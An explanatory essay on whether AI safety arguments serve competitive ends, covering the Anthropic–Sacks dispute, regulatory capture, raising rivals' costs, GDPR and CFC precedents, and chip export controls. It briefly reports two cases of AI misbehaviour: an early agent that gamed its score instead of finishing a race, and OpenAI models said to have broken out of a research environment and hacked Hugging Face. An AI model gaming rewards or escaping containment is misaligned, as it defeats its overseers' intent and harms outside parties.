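# When AI safety arguments double as tools of competitive advantage

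## What does it mean for a safety argument to serve a competitive purpose?

A safety argument is a claim that a product, company or country poses a danger, or commits an ethical wrong, that justifies a rule or restriction. In AI, these arguments come from the firms that build the systems, as well as investors, governments and outside critics. Rules create winners and losers, so many people who make these arguments would profit if lawmakers accepted them, and many who dismiss them would profit if lawmakers did nothing. Someone uses a safety argument strategically when they make it at least partly for commercial or political gain. A public quarrel over such use broke out in Washington in October 2025 and was still going at the end of 2026.

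### The quarrel between Anthropic and David Sacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 13 October 2025, its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay on his fears about AI. Clark (2025) called current AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He recalled a boat-racing game from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The AI agent playing it had learned to circle a high-score barrel, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Clark thought today's language models, which also optimize for an imperfect score, had the same problem, and he worried that AI was starting to write code for its own successors. He proposed a fairly mild policy,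 in which the public would force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But a reader who suspected his motives would notice his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his charge that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

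Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared the transparency rules he favoured to food and medicine labels, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would help everyone. A threshold is the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed to the threshold in California's SB 53. The law, which Anthropic had backed, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of that exemption, and that it had no reason to hurt startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

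The exemption is a good answer, at least for SB 53. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies only to startups that build apps on Claude. Anthropic could sensibly want plenty of those and very few that train competing models. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic had caused the "state regulatory frenzy". States had passed more than 100 AI laws by that December, most of them about deepfakes or disclosure.

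Sacks left his job as AI czar in March 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*) and went on to lead the president's council of science advisers. In August, the investor Gavin Baker was a guest on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks called the idea hubristic and repeated his accusation that the company was using fear to win rules only it could easily meet.

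Amodei replied at length on X that whether regulation concentrates power depends on what the regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller challengers. For instance, the testing process it had urged on the government would put frontier models through harder tests than models some way behind. Sacks answered that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait in line while China raced ahead. Kahn sided with Amodei, conceding that big restaurant chains probably find health rules easier to follow than a family café does, but said the public is still better off with the rules. The argument has not changed much since. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published another letter asking for federal regulation of all frontier companies, which Terry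 (2026) introduced wearily in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

Sacks had financial interests of his own. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he was shaping federal AI policy. White House ethics waivers allowed him to do so. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham". A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Fortune (2025), found that he had positioned himself to profit from the president's directives. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

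Some of Anthropic's defenders were not neutral either. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, whose venture firm holds a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said the charge of capture would be "far more compelling" if it had not come from Sacks and from Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company. That is a reason to check what Sacks said, but not a reason to think he was wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue is not a reason to think Clark was wrong.

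### Sincerity, validity and competitive effect

Sacks's post raises three questions in one sentence. Sincerity is whether the speaker believes the argument. Validity is whether the danger is real and the proposed measure would reduce it without unacceptable drawbacks, regardless of what the speaker believes. Competitive effect is who would gain or lose market position if the measure were adopted. "Fear-mongering" suggests both that Clark doesn't mean what he says and that there is nothing to fear, while "regulatory capture" is about who benefits. Answering one of the three questions doesn't answer the other two.

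Suppose the head of a robot company believes that a rival's cheaper batteries catch fire in damp rooms, and asks for a ban on them. Laboratory tests then find no difference between the two companies' batteries, so the warning was false even though it was sincere.

Suppose a salesman of voice-authentication software tells banks that criminals are cloning customers' voices. He thinks this is false but says it because it sells software. Criminals are in fact doing this, and the software stops them, so his warning is true even though he doesn't believe it.

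Finally, a company that makes a medical chatbot discovers that all such chatbots, including its own, get children's doses wrong. It builds a check that works, reports the problem to the regulator, and asks for the check to be made compulsory. Children are safer, and the company takes customers from its competitors during the year they spend catching up. The warning was sincere, true and profitable. It was also strategic if the company spoke partly because it expected to profit, but we can't tell that from the profit alone.

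In the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic, the evidence on sincerity mostly favours Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". One journalist's impression is weak evidence, but Sacks himself has since softened his position. In March 2026 he conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but said that "regardless" its programme was a form of regulatory capture, because it helped big companies and built barriers that newcomers could not cross. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-monitoring project, reported the remarks approvingly. This argument differs from his October 2025 accusation of fear-mongering, which implied that Anthropic was insincere, because a company can sincerely support a rule that crushes its competitors.

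The two sides disagree about whether the safety argument is valid. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Evidence about AI systems and the rules proposed for them would settle the matter. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That counts in favour of Clark's fears no matter what Anthropic earns. But a safety argument also has to show that the proposed rules would work, and the incident doesn't show that a federal testing agency would have prevented the break-in.

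The competitive effect of a safety rule depends on its details, above all on where it sets the threshold for coverage. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, as a frontier model. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that in time the bill would "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This objection is better than his original one, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that covers a handful of giants today will cover ordinary startups later unless somebody raises it. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 has less of this problem, because a company with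 little revenue stays below it however much computing its money buys.

Export controls and restrictions on open-weight models also come up constantly in the quarrel. An export control is a government restriction on selling or transferring goods, software or technology abroad. Anthropic wants strict controls on advanced chips bound for China, and Sacks complains that the company would make sellers ask Washington's permission to ship chips anywhere. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor both built on a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. In ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks cited them to argue that branding such models as stolen goods would deprive American companies of cheap models to build on. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wants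 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release, with exemptions for less capable models from startups and universities.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the term there. Economists had tended to explain regulation as a remedy for market failures. Stigler started instead from the state's power to forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, which makes it useful to any industry that can control it. He concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...".

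He explained this by how easily different groups can organise. A hypothetical rule might bring five companies $20 million each and cost 50 million customers $3 each. Customers would lose $150 million in total and the companies would gain $100 million, so the rule would do more harm than good. But each company would readily pay for lobbyists, while no customer would spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save $3. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the explanation to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small, compact groups can act together more easily than large, scattered ones. Politicians then hear from well-informed producers who can help their campaigns, and hardly at all from consumers. The same logic applies to standards bodies, where experts, many of them company employees, agree on technical specifications that laws and contracts may then adopt. Few members of the public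 attend their meetings.

Stigler overstated the point. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites his most famous line as the main example. Sam Peltzman, an economist in the same tradition, gave a more careful version, which Conversable Economist (2022) describes. A rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear that expense far better than small innovators. The 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to exit.

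Sacks's revised charge was that Anthropic's programme is capture because it would help big companies, but that meets only half of the definition. Capture also requires that the rule departs from the public interest, which depends on whether the danger is real and whether the rule works. Competitive effect alone therefore can't establish capture.

Stigler's account also does not fit the AI industry neatly. He described producers who combine against consumers, but AI companies are split over regulation. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed, while OpenAI, Google and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for federal action against state AI laws. If an industry can get rules passed for its own benefit, it can also get them blocked or removed in the same way.

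### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of coalition that Stigler's theory had left out. Many towns in the American South once banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet or even like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban and the bootleggers gave them quieter help, so the ban was easier to pass and harder to repeal than it would have been with either group alone.

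The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believe that AI could bring disaster. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competitors. The comparison is a useful warning to look for the second group behind the first, but it doesn't establish whether the Baptists are right about the danger.

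The comparison breaks down when one company is both the preacher and the bootlegger. In Yandle's story the preacher is believable partly because he has no whisky to sell. Anthropic warns about AI and also sells it, so a listener can't separate its warnings from its interests by asking which group is speaking. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about AI, but still calls its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from framing safety as a problem.

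Another difference works in Anthropic's favour. The bootlegger ignored the Sunday law, so it didn't burden him, but a frontier developer that wins a safety rule has to obey it. The developer gains an advantage only if the rule hurts its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs.

Andreessen's own side is a similar coalition. Some opponents of AI rules sincerely fear that regulation will kill small companies or give China the lead, and investors with large AI portfolios welcome their support. In November 2025, Andreessen wrote, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," while his firm was lobbying to have state AI laws set aside.

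## How can a safety rule help one company at the expense of its rivals?

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company can profit from a rule that also costs it money. They were writing about antitrust law, and many of their examples are boycotts and exclusive contracts, but they also included product standards and government regulation as ways to raise rivals' costs.

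### The economics of raising rivals' costs

When a rival's costs rise, it cuts its output straight away. A large firm can then raise its price or take more of the market, even if the rival stays in business. The large firm may not have to spend much to bring this about. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator". Predatory pricing, the better-known way to get rid of a competitor, is often a poor strategy. A large firm sells below cost until a small one goes under, and then raises its prices. Because the large firm sells more, it loses money faster than its victim, and the profits that are supposed to repay it may never come.

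Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Each small firm keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. If a rule raises that marginal cost, the small firms make less and the market price goes up. With slopes in place of the elasticities that Salop and Scheffman used, and with the dominant firm's output held fixed, the price rise is

Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

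where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, s is how many more units they would supply for each extra dollar of price, and d is how many fewer units customers would buy. The dominant firm gains if Δp is bigger than the increase in its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $3 to the small firms' marginal cost and $1 to the dominant firm's average cost. If s is 200 and d is 100, the price rises by $2 and the dominant firm makes an extra $1 on every unit. If customers are much readier to walk away and d is 1,000, the price rises by only 50 cents and the dominant firm loses by the rule.

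Customers usually lose too, because they pay more. Salop and Scheffman allowed that customers might gain if the change also made the product more attractive, as a safety standard could. But their measure of welfare counts only profits and the benefit to customers. It leaves out bystanders, such as the people saved by a rule that stops an AI model from helping somebody build a weapon.

### A worked example

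Many proposed AI rules would impose a fixed cost, such as a round of tests before release, which is the same however many customers a company has. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the traditional theory mostly dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs to serve one more customer, so prices stay the same as long as every firm stays in the market and can afford to carry on as before. In that case, the incumbent pays for the tests and gains nothing. It gains if a rival leaves, shrinks or never starts.

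Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests. An incumbent with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it. An entrant with $40 million in revenue pays 25% and closes down. The incumbent then picks up some of the entrant's customers and no longer has to match its prices. If that adds $40 million a year to the incumbent's profit, the law leaves it $30 million a year better off, even though it can truthfully say that the law costs it $10 million.

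With these numbers, the incumbent breaks even if there is a one-in-four chance that the entrant will fail. But revenue is a crude measure of what a startup can afford. One with $500 million from investors could pay for the tests for years, and the incumbent would have gained nothing by lobbying.

Suppose instead that the law exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue. The entrant stays, so the incumbent doesn't gain the $40 million a year and loses $10 million a year. If the incumbent could have had either version and asked for the exemption, it gave up $40 million a year, which is decent evidence that it wasn't trying to shut out companies of that size. The threshold in SB 53 is therefore a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush startups. It would be weaker evidence if legislators would have insisted on an exemption anyway, because the company would then have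 given up nothing by supporting it.

The exemption also doesn't help mid-sized rivals. A firm with $600 million in revenue would pay about 1.7% of it for the tests, roughly seventeen times the incumbent's share. If the firm's annual profit is $12 million, the tests would take most of it. A firm like that may worry the incumbent far more than a startup does, so an incumbent could campaign for the exemption, be praised for sparing small firms, and still hurt the competitor it cares about. A firm just below the $500 million line might put off growing, or sell itself to the incumbent, because crossing the line would bring a $10 million bill.

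### Other ways for a rule to favour one company

If the incumbent already runs the tests, the law adds nothing to its costs, so it loses nothing even with the exemption in place. A second giant that has never done the testing has to spend $10 million. The incumbent could fairly say that the law removes a disadvantage, since it had been paying for a public benefit and its rival had not. But it would also have a reason to want the law to require its own tests instead of equally good ones that other companies use.

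The same rule can burden some companies more than others when they work in different ways. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for big firms that relied on machines.

A rule can also make a rival's business model impossible. Suppose a law required developers to watch for misuse of their models and cut off offenders. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but one that publishes an open-weight model could not, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded. The law would help closed developers. Whether it was justified would depend on the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add beyond what existing tools make possible.

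Foundation models are large models that companies can adapt to many uses. Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that open versions reduce the worry that a few companies will control the market, but bring growing safety risks and the potential for abuse. They also noted that a company that dominates open-source AI can attract talent, win loyal users and influence the field's direction. Companies that defend open models may therefore also be protecting their market position.

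A safety rule can also help a company by making scarce inputs harder for its rivals to get. Vipra and Korinek count shortages of computing power, data and skilled staff among the barriers to entry in AI. If a security law allowed companies to train large models only in certified data centres, and three AI companies owned all of those centres, a startup would have to rent from a competitor at whatever price the competitor chose. An ethical rule could have a similar effect. However good the case for paying writers, if developers had to buy a licence for every text they train on, the richest could afford it and many others could not.

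Finally, a rule can move the burden of safety work from one part of the industry to another. For example, one company may build the model behind a hospital's chatbot and another may adapt it for medicine. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, used game theory to study how two such companies would respond to minimum safety requirements. They found that a badly designed minimum can make the product less safe, because the company that builds the model leaves the safety work to the one that adapts it. Better-designed rules improved safety and could leave both companies better off. A bad rule that favors the builder could result from lobbying, but it could equally result from a drafting mistake.

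### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Evidence from AI is thin, so the best measurements come from privacy law. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied how the GDPR affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. It covered the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, or more than 27,000 sites after removing duplicates and sites that could not be scanned. A program posing as a French visitor opened each home page 14 times between May and December and recorded which outside suppliers the page contacted.

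In the first week after enforcement began, the average number of suppliers per site fell about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites disproportionately kept the big suppliers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of every firm's percentage market share, so that a monopoly scores 10,000, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Among advertising suppliers it rose by 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the overall index would have fallen by 6%.

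The two giants still lost customers. Facebook, for instance, fell from about 50% of the sites to 45%. They gained market share because their competitors lost more.

This differs somewhat from the worked example, where an entrant can't afford to comply, because here the customers chose which suppliers to keep. Sites wanted fewer suppliers, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the sites may have kept the large ones because those had better products or looked legally safer. Concentration rose by the same 25 points on sites with a consent tool as on sites without one, which is evidence against the popular theory that big companies would win because users would more readily give consent to names they knew. The result also didn't require Google to lobby, so a rule can have a large competitive effect without anyone using a safety argument strategically.

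A larger study by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. It also found that the market became more concentrated, and that most suppliers lost share.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 17% figure. Overall concentration was back to its old level by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no control group of unaffected sites, so they put more trust in the sudden drop than in the slow recovery. They also had no price data, so they can't say whether anyone paid more. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so the study mostly shows how companies reacted to a law they feared but had not yet seen enforced.

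We can learn even less about AI from the study. A website can drop an advertising supplier by deleting some code, while a company that has built its product on one AI model may find it harder to leave. The GDPR also had no revenue threshold to spare Google's small competitors, whereas SB 53 has one that spares small AI developers. Nervous customers might behave similarly in both markets, though. A hospital that could be sued over a chatbot's mistakes may well choose the most famous supplier, even if the law exempts the smaller ones. We can't estimate the size of that effect from a study of website trackers.

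### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont supported restrictions on one of its best-known products, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which posed a real danger. In the 1970s it was the world's largest maker of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned about the cost to an industry that it said employed more than 200,000 Americans.

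*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont's interests changed. Johnson Wax and other consumer companies abandoned CFC sprays in 1975, and a US ban on most of them followed. This left American producers with too many factories and little power to raise prices. DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale, and the company stopped funding the research. It later expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. They were also hard to make, so there would be fewer competitors. DuPont needed governments to create the market for this potentially lucrative product.

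In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000, while scientists were still arguing over what had caused the hole. Measurements from aircraft soon linked it to chlorine, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

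People who have studied the case disagree about DuPont's motives. The company says it followed the science, and one executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe don't think this settles much, because DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. They think profit, the politics of the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules mattered. Some observers have suspected that expiring patents played a part, which DuPont officials denied. A Greenpeace pamphlet, *Du Pont*, takes the harshest view, that the chemical industry had always meant to control the market for replacements.

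The mixed explanation seems the most convincing. DuPont's scientists had good reasons for their conclusion, and the company changed its position when it had something to sell. It also became much less worried about the new chemicals than about the old ones, which fits this explanation. When environmental groups turned against HCFCs, a family of substitutes that did less damage to ozone but still some, DuPont argued that they were necessary for the transition.

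The treaty was still worthwhile. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Some companies lost out, mainly small producers in developing countries that couldn't make the replacements. DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and limited HCFCs. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute.

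Maxwell and Briscoe concluded that environmentalists should look for companies like this and form coalitions of "the green and the greedy". They were recommending the kind of alliance that Yandle warned about in his story of bootleggers and Baptists. This is good advice when the Baptists are right about the harm. An AI company with safety tools to sell could be a useful ally in the same way, but we can't judge from the ozone case whether the danger the company describes is real. Researchers would have to establish that, as atmospheric scientists did for CFCs.

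### Are AI safety rules unusually easy to capture?

Two years before the quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic, Vipra and Korinek argued that the economics of foundation models push the market towards monopoly. Training a leading model costs a great deal and each additional use costs very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Being first also helps. They warned that this concentration could lead to more regulatory capture, and that leading companies that had become powerful this way might then use "strategic lobbying" to keep newcomers out.

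Their remedy was more regulation. They wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers, and thought regulators might need to treat the top developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, price and access. They also saw a possible benefit in concentration, since companies under less competitive pressure might release products more slowly and spend more on safety. Brookings, which published the paper, discloses funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, though it is hard to see what those companies would gain from a call to regulate them like utilities. The monopoly had not arrived by late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing at the frontier.

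In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture because the technology is complicated, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Regulators who don't understand a technology must learn about it from the people who build it. Stigler's point about organised producers and inattentive customers applies here too.

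These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that AI is unusual. Drug regulation and banking also involve complicated products, high stakes and powerful companies. So did the CFC industry. Fewer than half a dozen major producers stood to benefit from the phase-out, and one of DuPont's scientists sat on the expert panel whose findings led to it. All the conditions Metcalf describes were present and DuPont expected to profit, yet the treaty served the public. At most, then, the argument is a reason to inspect AI safety rules closely before adopting them.

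Metcalf worries mainly that capture will produce safety rules that enrich incumbents. But Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) and found them mostly worried that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals too much. Fifteen pointed to companies' power to set the agenda, and ten to their influence over academic research. Safety work can help a company avoid rules. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques such as encryption and synthetic data, which companies present as protecting privacy, can also put their data operations beyond the reach of existing law.

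More recent evidence suggests that attempts at influence are common. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, searched 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. But lobbyists were bound to be busy at these events, and a case can fit a pattern without having changed a law. Without a similar count for drugs or banking, we can't tell from this number whether AI is worse.

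In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same fears. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents and go out of date, so legislators should usually leave new technology to the general law of negligence, fraud and contract. This would remove many chances for companies to write rules for their rivals, but it also suits companies that want no new rules. A serious gap in the proposal is that courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which works tolerably well for a defective chatbot but much less well for the kind of disaster Clark and Amodei say they worry about.

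## Do export controls on chips and models protect safety or market position?

An export control stops a sale because of what the buyer might do with the goods. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep its best AI chips out of China, and in June 2026 it applied one to an American AI model. The controls hold back Chinese companies that compete with American ones. American officials say the purpose is security, which China's government calls an excuse.

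### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and for which countries. How it reviews applications matters as much as whether it requires a licence. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" an exporter has a real chance of approval. The rules also cover the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

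The Bureau ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Its stated purpose, quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), was to stop China from using advanced computing for "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", as well as for intelligence and surveillance. Nvidia's A100 just met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed the chip's connection to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling it to China as the A800, then did much the same with its next chip,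 the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test, so the rule covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's TPP but plenty of fast memory, making it much better at running models than at training them.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended export licensing worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy nearly freely, about two dozen countries including China could buy almost nothing, and roughly 150 others would have faced limits. Brookings called those limits "byzantine and problematic". Some of its funders, such as Microsoft and Amazon, build data centres in these countries, though others made similar complaints. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted to keep a version of the tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better, and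 warned that too much control would shut American companies out of major markets. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The government then changed its mind repeatedly about chips for China. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by moving chips of that class to case-by-case review. Trump also imposed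 a 25% duty on such chips passing through the United States on their way to China, according to Covington (2026).

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in another country, and this one closes that gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on more than twice that many chips (2,048 H800s, which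 have the same TPP as the H200).

The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, is exempt from the remote-access control. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

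As of December 2026, China can't legally get Nvidia's newest chips but can apply for H200s, and someone must obtain a licence before it can rent much computing power abroad. But Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported in November that the company had also left them out of its sales forecast.

### What each party says and what it stands to gain

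| Party | Stated reason | Commercial or political interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tight controls keep powerful AI from an authoritarian state | Weaker Chinese rivals and more chips for American buyers |
| Nvidia | Bans hand the market to Huawei and cost America its influence | Sales to China |
| OpenAI | Democracies should lead in AI and avoid risky Chinese models | Fewer cheap competitors, and freedom to build data centres abroad |
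| Cloud providers | Strict limits push friendly countries towards China | Foreign customers, and first call on scarce chips |
| US government | Chips help China's army, spies and censors | Duties, a bargaining chip in trade talks, and an industrial lead |
| China's government | The controls are protectionism and break trade rules | Foreign chips now, and a home market for Chinese chips later |

Anthropic has asked for tighter controls under both presidents. In March 2025 it urged the Trump administration to close the "loophole" that let Nvidia sell the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). A month later, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) defended the diffusion rule and asked for parts of it to be stricter. It argued that by 2027 training AI on older chips could cost ten times as much as training it on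 the latest American ones. Its other argument, that the rule would ensure new data centres went up "in America by American firms", is about industry more than weapons. Anthropic's formal submission also spoke of maintaining "America's AI dominance", and Anthropic would be one of the dominant companies.

But Anthropic's stance has also cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that no other frontier developer had done this. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. It's hard to see that as an attempt to please an investor whose chips Anthropic needs. Still, a company that wanted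 above all to beat its Chinese rivals might do the same.

The cloud providers' positions fit their interests more closely. Microsoft and Oracle attacked the diffusion rule, which would have limited where they could put chips. In November 2025 Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have let American customers buy scarce chips before Chinese ones. The January 2026 rule similarly requires an exporter to show that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. The exporter also can't ship more than half as many chips to China as it has shipped in the United States. The Bureau says this stops China's computing power from outgrowing America's, which is a reasonable security aim. It also benefits every large American buyer of chips, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

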